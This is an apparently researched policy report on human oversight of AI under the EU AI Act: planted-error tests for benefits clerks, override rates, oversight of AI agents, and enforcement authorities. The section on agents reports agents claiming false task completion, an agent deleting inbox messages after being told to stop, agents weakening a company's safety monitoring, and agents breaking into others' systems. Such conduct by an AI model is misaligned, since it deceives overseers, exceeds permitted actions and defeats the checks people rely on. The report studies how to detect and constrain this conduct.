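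The assessment also covers only the supplier's side. The benefits office does not have to pass one before it starts using the software.

### The standard on human oversight is still a draft

If a provider follows a harmonised standard, authorities must presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. A provider may ignore the standards, but must then defend its own reading of words such as "effectively".

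The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC approved the first of these standards, EN 18286 on quality management, in June 2026, according to their *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October. A week later, the European Parliament's research service reported that the others were still in development. CEN and CENELEC say that EN 18286 also addresses human oversight, but a company can follow a well-documented procedure and still design a screen on which nobody would notice a namesake.

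The draft standard on human oversight is prEN 18229-3. The committee originally planned to cover logging, transparency and human oversight together in EN 18229-1, and older texts such as VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) still use that number. By July 2026 the committee had split the material into three parts, leaving only logging in Part 1. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists the three parts separately.

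Germany's standards body published the draft on 7 August 2026 and accepted comments until 7 October. According to the table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft covers retrospective review, intervention after an alert and continuous monitoring. It also has clauses on overload and on limiting the risk that a provider leaves to the deployer. Another clause is headed "Testing for automation bias". Laux and Ruschemeier feared that suppliers would treat a warning in the manual as enough to meet the duty to make overseers aware of this bias, and a testing clause could prevent that. The kind of test matters, because showing clerks wrong recommendations would reveal far more than asking them whether they trust the software too much.

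Laux and Ruschemeier also wanted standards to bind deployers. According to the scope on the British standards body BSI's page for the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft is aimed mainly at organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, so an office that buys finished software would find little in it about its own duties.

To speed up work, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that a draft can skip the formal vote if its public enquiry goes well. Comments from the enquiry then wait for the next version. If a psychologist commented during the enquiry that the automation bias test was too easy, the first edition could still contain that test, and suppliers who passed it could claim the presumption of compliance once the Commission cited the standard. CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates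 complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards bodies work, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### Checklists or experiments?

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect compliance tests to fall between two extremes. At one extreme, an auditor works through a checklist, such as whether somebody has made the overseer aware of automation bias, whether the overseer has received adequate training, and whether there is a stop button.

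A small company can complete a checklist cheaply, without hiring researchers. But the benefits clerk may read the warning, take the course, find the button and still confirm every wrong refusal. Longer lists help only to a degree. Langer and colleagues point out that one could add requirements endlessly, such as particular skills or a maximum shift length. Each would describe a condition for good oversight, but the auditor still would not know how many errors the clerk catches.

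Researchers can test oversight directly by watching real overseers at work. They record whether the overseers notice wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and choose the right outputs to override. They can also compare designs, for example by giving half the clerks an explanation of the output and the other half the original income record. These studies provide direct evidence, but they require people who know how to run them, and one study is often not enough. The results may also not apply to other kinds of oversight. Someone monitoring a driverless car has to stay alert for hours, whereas someone reviewing loan decisions may need training in ethical reasoning.

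Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives unclear results. That would miss some of the worst cases, because an office with purely formal oversight can still get clear results on a checklist. It would be better to use the checklist to fail offices quickly. If a clerk has no power to grant a claim, the review is useless, and no experiment is needed to show it. Offices that pass should then test what their clerks catch, at least where a mistake could make someone lose their home.

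The office should also set the pass mark before it sees the results. Langer and colleagues warn that without testable standards, almost any oversight arrangement could count as compliant, because an organisation can always argue afterwards that it chose the best one.

### Spain's official guide

Spain's AI supervisor has recommended a simple experiment. Its non-binding guide (AESIA, 2025) goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph, using an insulin pump and a system that proposes financial aid for families as examples. The guide came out of a pilot scheme with companies and potential supervisory authorities. In both examples, AESIA wants a person to validate each output before it takes effect, which is stricter than the Act's general rule.

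To deal with automation bias, AESIA suggests a "forced error" mode, in which the software deliberately produces some wrong outputs. For example, it might propose an amount of aid that does not fit a family's income and needs. The official should notice this, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct range. The supplier builds the mode, and the office uses it before launch and during training to test how well staff can monitor the system.

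The guide does not specify how many errors to plant or what share of them officials should catch. It lists 32 documents that could help demonstrate compliance, mostly manuals, requirements and descriptions of governance. Only one concerns forced errors, and it is a manual describing the function. None is specifically a record of how staff performed, so an office could assemble all 32 without knowing whether its officials had spotted any planted errors.

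### Why the override rate misleads

AESIA also wants systems to record what the software proposed and what the person did. Any office with such records can calculate its override rate in minutes, so managers and inspectors will be tempted to use that rate as evidence of whether oversight works.

The clerks with false alarm rates of 10% and 2% each catch 30 of the software's 50 errors in 1,000 outputs, but the first also overturns 95 correct outputs, while the second overturns only 19.

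| | Overrides | Override rate | Share of overrides that were right | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0% | – | 50 |
| Harmful clerk | 125 | 12.5% | 24% | 115 |
| Useful clerk | 49 | 4.9% | 61% | 39 |

An inspector who saw frequent overrides as a sign of independent judgement would praise the harmful clerk. A minimum override rate of 10% would make things worse, because the useful clerk would have to override another 51 outputs. The clerk had missed only 20 errors, so at least 31 of those outputs would be correct. A maximum rate would not help either, since a clerk who approves everything would meet it.

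The office learns much more by rechecking the overrides. Without opening the other 875 files, a colleague who rechecked the harmful clerk's 125 overrides would find 30 correct and 95 wrong, which means the review added a net 65 mistakes. However, this method does not reveal missed errors, so a clerk who corrects one obvious mistake a year and approves everything else would get a perfect score.

The colleague also needs to know what the clerk could see at the time. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (Phiri, 2026), a post on a European Commission forum, gives the example of a clinician who overrides a recommendation that an AI system made with high confidence. Six months later, the hospital may have a record of the override but not of the confidence score, the model version or whether the clinician could still have intervened. The post promotes a framework for keeping such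 records and contains no data, but the problem is real. If the office has since corrected its income records, nobody can tell whether the clerk overlooked the namesake or never had the chance to notice.

### A test with planted errors

To measure how many errors a clerk misses, someone has to know where the errors are. The office can plant invented claims with wrong recommendations, as it might to keep clerks alert. A standard formula gives the number of errors it needs:

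n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

Here p is the expected detection rate, m is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For a detection rate of 60% and a margin of ten percentage points, n is about 92. If the clerk caught 55 of the 92 errors, the true rate would probably lie between 50% and 70%.

Without planted errors, the office would need roughly 1,850 ordinary cases to find 92 errors, assuming the software gets 5% of cases wrong. An experienced colleague would have to recheck all of those cases.

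Planting errors saves most of the colleague's work but not necessarily the clerk's. If one file in 20 contains a planted error, the clerk still has to process about 1,850 files, which takes 46 working days at 40 files a day. With an error in every third file, the test would take only about seven working days, but the clerk would soon suspect everything and probably catch more errors than usual. Ten clerks could share the slower test and finish in five days, producing a figure for the office as a whole. Each would see only about nine planted errors, so the margin of error for each clerk would be more than 30 points, and managers should not use the results to rank individuals.

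The office also has to count the correct outputs that clerks overturn, and ordinary files are enough for this. If a clerk catches 60% of errors, the office needs about 520 correct outputs, or about 550 ordinary files, to tell a false alarm rate of 2% from the break-even rate of about 3.2%. The colleague would need to recheck only the roughly 27 files in which the clerk overrode the output.

AESIA would confine forced errors to test environments, because in live use they could cause real mistakes. Putting an invented claim in the live queue avoids most of this danger if the office removes it before any letter or payment goes out. It also better shows how clerks normally work, since clerks in a training room know they are being tested. The office should still tell its staff that it uses such files.

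Planted errors test only whether clerks catch the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant. If all 92 errors involve people with the same name, the office learns nothing about whether clerks notice outdated income records. The office should therefore copy errors from successful appeals and from random checks of old files, and add new kinds as it discovers them.

### Who should test, and how often

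The supplier should test the screen with clerks from several offices before selling the software, because only the supplier can easily change the screen. But the supplier cannot reproduce the pressure of a particular office, and it has a commercial interest in passing the test. The office can test its clerks under real conditions, though it may prefer errors that are easy to catch, because they make its oversight look good. Someone independent of both should choose the planted claims, or at least inspect a sample of them.

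Langer and colleagues do not settle how often to repeat a test, but they mention software updates and staff changes as possible occasions. The office should also retest after any large increase in caseload. A single test before launch would also miss a gradual decline in clerks' attention, or software that gets worse while clerks keep trusting it, as the physicians did in the heart sound trial.

Planting a few claims regularly would deal with both problems. If ten clerks each received two planted claims a week, the office would reach 92 in less than five weeks. Two clerks would take 23 weeks, and the supplier might update the software in that time. Small offices could combine their results if they use the same version and work in similar conditions, and each could still recheck its own overrides.

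### When nobody agrees on the right answer

Whether a refusal is fair may not be a question of fact, unlike whether an income record belongs to the applicant. Langer and colleagues note that there are several definitions of fairness, and that no system can satisfy them all at once. The office could choose one definition and test whether clerks apply it. The test would measure how faithfully they follow the office's policy, but the policy itself might be unfair.

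Some tests avoid part of the dispute. The office could write pairs of claims that differ only in the applicant's nationality and give clerks the two versions weeks apart. If clerks regularly confirm the refusal for one nationality and overturn it for the other, the difference will be hard to defend under most definitions of fairness. This test would not detect a rule that treats everyone alike on paper but mainly harms one group, such as a demand for documents that refugees rarely have.

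Such patterns usually show up only in totals, so the office should also test the managers who read those totals. It could give a manager an invented monthly report in which the software refuses single parents twice as often as couples. The difference may have a legitimate reason, but a manager who does not investigate it fails the test.

Other cases depend on individual judgement, such as whether an illness excuses a missed deadline. Three experienced officials could decide each of these cases separately, and the office could mark a clerk's answer as wrong only if all three agreed on a different one. For the remaining cases, it could check whether the clerk had read the medical letter and given reasons that address it.

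## Can people oversee AI agents?

A benefits office can test its clerks with planted errors because the software gives them one recommendation per claim to accept or reject. An *AI agent* instead carries out a whole task through many actions, such as searching records, filling in forms and sending emails. It soon takes more actions than anyone can approve, including some that nobody can undo, and the reviewer often sees only a summary. People can still oversee an agent, but they have to rely less on approving each step and more on setting limits in advance, checking samples of its actions and having a working way to stop it.

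### A benefits claim in six steps

Suppose the office replaces its software with an agent, which again confuses the housing applicant with her namesake.

| What the agent does | Can the office undo it? |
|---|---|
| Reads her application | There is nothing to undo |
| Searches the income register and opens the namesake's record | No, it has already read a stranger's data |
| Enters an income of €3,400 in her file | Yes, if a log shows the change |
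| Emails her landlord that no payment will come | No, the landlord knows |
| Sends her a refusal | Only partly, because a later payment cannot reverse an eviction |
| Closes the claim | Yes, if someone notices the mistake |

The clerk then receives a summary: "Income checked against register. Above limit. Applicant informed." Nothing in it looks wrong, but it leaves out that the register contained two people with the same name.

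Each step may involve several actions. If the agent handles 200 claims a day and takes 30 actions on each, a clerk who spends ten seconds on every action will need almost 17 hours to approve one day's work. Mistakes also accumulate over a long chain of actions. If 99.5% of actions are correct, mistakes are independent of each other, and nothing later corrects them, about 14% of claims will contain at least one mistake.

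Summaries can also be false. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites research on agents that reported a task as complete when the state of the system showed otherwise. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 software developers who use agents, and 41% said they often encountered agents that claimed to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken. The office should therefore compile the clerk's summary from its own records, not from the agent's account.

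### What developers check and what they skip

Most research on supervising agents concerns software developers, whose agents write code and run commands on their computers. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that developers set limits beforehand, plan the work with the agent, watch it run and review the results. To save effort, some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

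Developers check the finished code more carefully than the actions that produced it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code. Yet a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code. Similarly, a benefits clerk could proofread every letter an agent drafts without noticing whose income record it opened.

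Developers who gave their agents more freedom did not compensate by checking requests more closely or adding safeguards. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%, compared with 43% of the others). This difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may hear about more problems. The survey relied on volunteers describing their own habits, so it cannot establish causes, but it gives the office little reason to expect that warning its clerks about risks will make them careful.

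People seem to pay less attention to an agent's requests for permission when the requests are repeated. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 practitioners how they handle these requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster.

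Salerno and colleagues also cite a finding that users of Claude Code, a coding agent, approve 93% of its permission requests. Like a low override rate, this proves little by itself, since most of the requests may have been harmless. But 77% of the practitioners said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain wider access, so an office might preserve its clerks' attention by asking them only about such actions.

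The approval request also has to give users something they can check. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who compared the old and new versions of the code were less likely to let through several risky types of action, perhaps because the comparison gave them something concrete to check.

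Even people who check an agent's work often miss errors that cause no visible failure. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced a hidden defect and sometimes an obvious one. Participants readily identified faulty work when a check failed. They often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran general checks that could not have exposed the problem. Using the namesake's income is a hidden defect, since the register returns a valid figure and the letter goes out without an error message.

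A better display may not solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of an agent that operates a computer. Participants who saw a detailed list of the agent's steps missed small errors that had large effects. A new design that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. The benefits clerk might read "assumed that the applicant is the person in record 2" and still miss the error.

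### Which forms of oversight still apply?

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers be able to understand a high-risk system, interpret its output, override it and stop it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) objects that these requirements assume people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and that somebody can halt or reverse its actions. The objection is strongest for live monitoring, because a clerk cannot read 6,000 actions as they happen. It applies less to the White Paper's other three forms of oversight, though each needs changes.

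Requiring approval in advance can work for selected actions. Sending every action to a reviewer would satisfy the letter of Article 14 "while defeating its purpose", according to *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026). If 60 of the day's 200 claims end in a recommended refusal, a clerk could review those 60 in six hours, at six minutes each. But the agent would have to wait for approval before emailing the landlord, and the clerk would need the income record as well as the summary.

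*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes some products that ask the user to approve a plan instead of each step. This reduces the number of requests, but it would not have helped the housing applicant, because the plan "Check income, decide, inform applicant" was sound.

How much human review an office needs also depends on the agent it buys. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 29.6% of cases and the other 39.2%. An office handling 200 claims a day would have to review about 59 with the first system and 78 with the second, a difference it could not predict from the accuracy figures alone.

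If an office keeps usable logs, it can review a sample of the agent's decisions afterwards. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20% of developers logged or audited their agents' actions. Suppose the agent makes the namesake mistake in one claim a day, and a clerk rechecks 40 of the 200 claims at random. The clerk has a 20% chance of picking the affected claim on any given day, and about an 89% chance of picking at least one in ten working days. By then ten people may have received wrong refusals. Sampling is therefore a good way to find recurring faults, though it does little to protect individual claimants.

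A stop function has to work without the agent's cooperation. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes an agent that a safety researcher had told to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox anyway and continued after being told to stop. The benefits office would be safer with a switch that cuts off the agent's access to the register and the mail system. The office would also need a list of unfinished claims, because an agent stopped between the fifth and sixth steps has already sent the letter.

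Limits set in advance become more important because they apply to every action, whether or not anyone is watching. The income register could return a record only if the date of birth matches, and the office could give the agent no way to write to landlords. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to oversee computer-using agents. The choice of method had more effect on how many problematic actions people encountered than on how well they corrected them, which is a reason to prevent such actions.

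*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that setting limits in advance is compatible with Article 14, but finds it unclear who would be responsible for them. Article 14 binds the provider, but under Article 26 the deployer could be responsible for deciding what the agent may do in a particular office. For the housing claim, the supplier would have to make such limits possible, and the office would have to choose them.

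Setting standing rules for an agent is difficult. Yan gave 113 people without a software background a simulated day in which an agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. One group had to approve or reject each action, another left the review to an AI model, and a third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for matters such as spending money and deleting things. The group with standing rules blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, 20 percentage points less than the group that reviewed each action and about 15 points less than the AI model.

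The standing rules failed mainly because people left most decisions for later. They set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", and they personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in their group. A limit protects claimants only if it determines beforehand whether an action is allowed, and "ask" returns that decision to a person who may be tired. Requiring approval for every action worked better in this experiment, but people had 18 actions to review, not 6,000.

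### Using AI to monitor the agent

An office could have a second AI system read the agent's log and send suspicious actions to the clerk. Suppose 30 of the day's 6,000 actions are wrong, and this monitor flags 120, including 24 of the wrong ones. At three minutes each, the clerk can examine all 120 in six hours.

| What the clerk reviews | Errors corrected | Correct actions overturned |
|---|---|---|
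| All 6,000 actions, if there were time | 18 | 597 |
| The 120 flagged actions | About 14 | About 10 |

The table keeps the assumption that the clerk catches 60% of errors and overturns 10% of correct outputs. With the monitor's help, the clerk improves the result slightly, because one in five flagged actions is wrong, compared with one in 200 overall. In practice, the clerk might overturn more than 10% of the correct flagged actions, because each comes with a warning.

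The office still needs random samples to find the six errors that the monitor missed. If the monitor uses the same model as the agent, it may share the agent's weaknesses, and both might accept the namesake's record. Yan mentions a separate test in which automated permission systems missed some actions that went beyond deliberately ambiguous instructions.

An office also cannot assume that the monitor will stay on. In October 2026, ABC News reported that, according to OpenAI, agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring. An agent should have no access to the settings or logs of the system that monitors it.

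Article 14 calls for oversight by natural persons, so the monitor can help the clerk but cannot be the overseer. The office would have to test the clerk and the monitor together on planted errors, including some the monitor is likely to miss.

### When is an agent a high-risk system?

All this is legally required only if the agent is a high-risk system. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* states that the Act has no separate category for agents but covers them under its general rules on AI systems and models. High-risk status depends on the intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. That purpose is easy to establish for benefits software but harder for a general office agent, which might both assess housing claims and order printer paper.

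In its draft guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission proposed treating a broadly marketed system as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples promoted them. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that providers may find hard to overcome, because many advertise their general-purpose products for recruitment or public administration.

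If the provider excludes benefits decisions and the office uses the agent for them anyway, the office may itself become the provider under Article 25, because it has changed the system's purpose. It would then have to ensure that people can oversee the agent and carry out the conformity assessment, which few town administrations could do for a system they did not build.

Under the draft guidelines, the European Commission would assess linked agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, so dividing the work among several agents would not avoid the rules either. For example, if one agent matched the income records, another calculated the entitlement and a third wrote the letter, the three would count as one high-risk system.

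The case is harder when a clerk asks a general assistant to "deal with my inbox" and the inbox contains a housing claim. The agent may assess the claim even though neither the provider nor the office's management intended it to. The draft guidelines focus on what the provider intended before selling the system, and do not explain whether one employee's instruction changes the system's purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could settle the question.

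The Commission describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary". Its AI Office has invited bids for work on evaluating agents' safety and security. The Commission also says that a model's autonomy and use of tools can help bring it under the stricter rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Those rules require the model's provider to manage risks, but they do not give the benefits office a competent overseer.

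In October 2026, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" (Euronews, cited in Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). The AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. Constantin reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers those incidents.

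### Should agents do work that nobody can supervise?

Supporters of limits, samples and AI monitors argue that approving every step was never good oversight. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines an overseer as someone who can intervene but need not take part in each decision. By that standard, a clerk who sets strict limits for an agent and investigates 40 of its claims a day may oversee it better than one who confirms 200 refusals. Faas and colleagues expect this kind of review after the fact to become more common as agents spread.

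The opposing view is that if people cannot supervise a use of AI, the law should not permit it. Kak and colleagues took this position on the White Paper in 2020, before agents were an issue. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) warn that mentioning a human in the loop reassures people without evidence that the human has any effect, though they do not call for a ban. They quote Ben Green, who argues that oversight policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government". An office could offer the same reassurance about agents by listing its limits, samples and monitor in an impact assessment without having tested them.

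Article 14 already supports part of the stricter view, because once the duties apply, a provider cannot lawfully sell an agent for benefits decisions if no arrangement makes oversight effective. The two sides would then disagree mainly about how much evidence the provider needs. Confident programmers missed hidden defects, which is a good reason to demand test results.

The answer can also differ between steps of the same claim. An agent could collect documents and calculate entitlements under firm limits, because a clerk can still correct a wrong figure before it affects anyone. Refusals and messages to landlords are harder to undo, so a person should check the original records before either is sent. An office without enough clerks for these checks should not let an agent refuse claims.

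## Who enforces oversight today, and with what powers?

In December 2026, the national data protection authority is the main regulator that can act against a benefits office that lets its clerks confirm refusals of housing assistance without reading them. From December 2027, market surveillance authorities will be able to enforce the AI Act's oversight duties too, but by June 2026 only nine of the 27 member states had designated all the authorities they need. Neither kind of authority can award the assistance to a refused applicant, who has to appeal to the office or go to court.

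### Data protection authorities

Under Article 58 of the GDPR, a data protection authority can demand records, enter premises, order an organisation to change how it handles personal data, or ban the processing. If it finds that the clerks' reviews are a token gesture, it can treat the refusals as solely automated and order the office to stop them. If the reviews are real but poor, it has fewer grounds to act, because the GDPR sets no general standard for human oversight. It could still act over the namesake, since the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate.

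The Dutch authority used these powers in December 2021, when it fined the tax administration €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of applicants' nationality in the childcare benefits affair. The government had resigned over the affair eleven months earlier. The fine covered the use of data and did not address the officials who had reviewed high risk scores without knowing the reasons for them.

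### Market surveillance authorities

The EU already relies on market surveillance authorities to keep dangerous toys and machines out of shops. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, they can also examine an AI provider's documentation, data sets and source code, monitor systems remotely, demand corrections and impose penalties. If a system endangers people's rights, Article 79 lets the authority order the supplier to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. Article 82 allows orders against a system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous.

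These powers work better against a faulty product than against a cursory human review. If the screen hides applicants' dates of birth, the authority can make the supplier add them for every office that uses the software. But if the screen is fine and one office gives its clerks only three minutes per file, withdrawing the software would also penalise offices that use it well. The authority would have to proceed against that office under Article 26 and show that its clerks lacked the necessary competence, training, authority or support. Testing whether clerks catch planted errors would provide good evidence of this, but the Act describes tests only for AI systems, not for the people who review their outputs.

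From 2 December 2027, offices must notify the authority of the results of their fundamental rights impact assessments (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). An inspector could use these results to decide where to look first, starting with the offices that describe their oversight in one sentence.

### The AI Office's new role

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, originally supervised mainly general-purpose AI models. The Digital Omnibus also gave it sole responsibility for certain AI systems, a change that Digital Policy Alert dates to 2 August 2026. Those systems include ones built into very large online platforms or search engines, and ones whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Exceptions include critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, but not benefits.

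Suppose a large AI company sells the benefits office an assistant based on its own model. The AI Office would check whether the company had designed it for effective oversight, and the national authority would check whether the benefits office had assigned a competent clerk. If a smaller company built the same assistant on somebody else's model, the national authority would supervise both the company and the benefits office. Splitting supervision could be awkward when the supplier and the benefits office blame each other for a missed error. A national authority that suspects the supplier can ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office must reply within four months but may decline the request.

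Within its own area, the AI Office has strong powers. Its officials can enter business premises, copy records and ask staff to explain them. It can make a company's promises legally binding, impose fines, and add periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. It must also publish its decisions and name the companies. Interviewing the people who review outputs would be a good way to investigate oversight, but the AI Office has authority over deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the same group as the provider, which excludes the clerks at a town benefits office.

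Some of the procedure is still unsettled. In November 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, published its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*.

### Bodies with narrower roles

Notified bodies can refuse or withdraw a certificate if a system fails their assessment, but none will examine the benefits software, because its supplier does the assessment itself. For AI in products such as medical devices, the Omnibus lets bodies that already certify those products assess the AI as well, if they apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. They assess the manufacturer's product and procedures, not whether a particular hospital gives its doctors time to disagree with the software.

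Article 77 gives a role to public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and ombudsmen. An equality body that suspects that the software unfairly refuses single parents can ask for the documents that the AI Act requires. If the documents don't show whether it does, the body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test. This is one of the Act's most useful provisions on discrimination, because an equality body understands unfair treatment but may not have engineers to run such a test.

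Under the Omnibus, Article 77 bodies now request those documents from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the provider or deployer where necessary. The bodies keep any power they have under other laws to ask a company directly. All 27 member states had named their Article 77 bodies by June 2026, but many still had no market surveillance authority to receive the requests. Austria, for example, had 19 Article 77 bodies but had not designated an authority. Six states had designated no authority at all, and others, such as Germany and France, had only draft laws.

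The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is both the data protection authority and the market surveillance authority for the EU's own institutions. If an EU agency used AI to sort job applications and its recruiters approved every rejection without reading it, the EDPS could investigate under both data protection law and the AI Act.

### Fines

The AI Act sets maximum fines, and member states write the detailed rules.

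| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| A provider sells a high-risk system that people cannot effectively oversee | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover |
| A deployer fails to assign competent, trained and supported overseers | €15 million or 3% |
| A company gives an authority incorrect or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% |
| An EU institution breaches its oversight duties | €750,000 |
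| An organisation breaches Article 22 of the GDPR | €20 million or 4% |

For large companies, the higher of the two amounts applies. Under the AI Act, the lower one applies to small and medium-sized companies and, since the Omnibus, to somewhat larger "small mid-caps". The maximum fine for software that no clerk can properly review would therefore be €1.2 million for a small supplier with a turnover of €40 million, and €60 million for a company with a turnover of €2 billion.

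The benefits office might not be fined, because both the AI Act and the GDPR let each member state decide whether and how far regulators may fine public authorities. The Netherlands allowed the fine against its tax administration, but Germany's federal data protection act rules out such fines. Taxpayers would pay any fine, rather than the managers who set the quotas, so an order to stop the refusals until clerks have time to read the files would probably change more.

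Article 99 also leaves the fundamental rights impact assessment off its list of breaches that carry the €15 million maximum fine. National law determines whether an office risks a penalty for a missing or empty assessment.

### Which authorities exist

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities. The Future of Life Institute tallied their progress as of 17 June 2026.

| Position in June 2026 | Member states |
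|---|---|
| Market surveillance and notifying authorities designated | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
| Draft law, announcement or only one authority | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
| No authority designated | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

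The official list was less complete in March 2026, naming contact points for only eight states, according to the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026). The European Commission marked three of the eight as awaiting a final national decision, and the list left out Finland and Hungary, which had already designated theirs. Since June, the upper house of Germany's parliament has cleared a law that concentrates supervision at the Federal Network Agency, according to the TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG*.

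Designations can also be misleading, because a country can count as complete while some duties still have no supervisor. Denmark counts as complete because a 2025 law named three authorities. But B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that when the transparency duties began in August 2026, the responsible ministry said it was still choosing who would supervise them. A bill had lapsed because of the March election, and the 2025 law presumably covered only the parts of the Act that applied at the time. Johan Busse, who chairs Denmark's Data Ethics Council, said that someone who finds an unlabelled deepfake has no real way to complain.

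States have also organised supervision very differently. Cyprus gave all supervision to its communications commissioner, while Ireland chose about 15 existing bodies, Euronews (2025) reported. Existing regulators know their sectors, which helps an inspector judge whether a refusal was right. But each body needs someone who understands AI, and a claimant may struggle to find the responsible one, so a state with several authorities must name one as the contact point for the public.

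The Act requires states to give these authorities enough money and expert staff, and to report on both to the Commission every two years. The Commission's overview of the authorities gives neither their funding nor their staff numbers. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That unit deals with the most advanced models, so its size indicates little about who will inspect benefits software. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, considers the Act's enforcement inadequate.

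Enforcement so far has concerned AI models. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commission asked more than 30 AI companies about safety, security and copyright on 1 September 2026. It then sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about safety incidents. According to Uuk, the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. No authority can penalise a provider under Article 14 or a benefits office under Article 26, because neither duty applies yet. The national authorities are still sharing their experience of market surveillance, as they did at a meeting of the European AI Board on 18 November.

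### What the refused applicant can do

The woman whose claim the office refused because of her namesake should normally start with an internal appeal. She should also ask the office for a copy of the personal data it used. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles her to this copy whether or not the decision was solely automated, and the office normally has a month to send it. The copy would show an income of €3,400 that is not hers. But the time limit for an appeal may also be a month, as it is for many social benefits in Germany, so she may have to appeal before she knows what went wrong.

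A successful appeal gets her the money, usually with arrears, but does not make the office look for other people with the same problem. The mistake may also go uncorrected if the official who decides the appeal sees the same screen as the clerk.

She can complain to the data protection authority at the same time, free of charge. The authority must investigate as far as appropriate and tell her about its progress or the outcome within three months. If it doesn't, she can take it to court. The authority can order the office to correct her record and to stop unlawful automated refusals, which would help other claimants too. But the CJEU held in 2024 that an authority need not take corrective action every time it finds a breach. The process can also be slow. In the SCHUFA case, the authority rejected OQ's complaint in June 2020, and the CJEU did not rule until December 2023.

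Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority about a suspected breach. The Commission has opened an online complaint tool for systems under the AI Office, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). In December 2026, the applicant could complain under Article 85 if the office handling her claim had refused it because of a banned social score, but she could not yet complain that a clerk had failed to review it. That complaint becomes possible in December 2027, or as late as August 2030 if the software is old.

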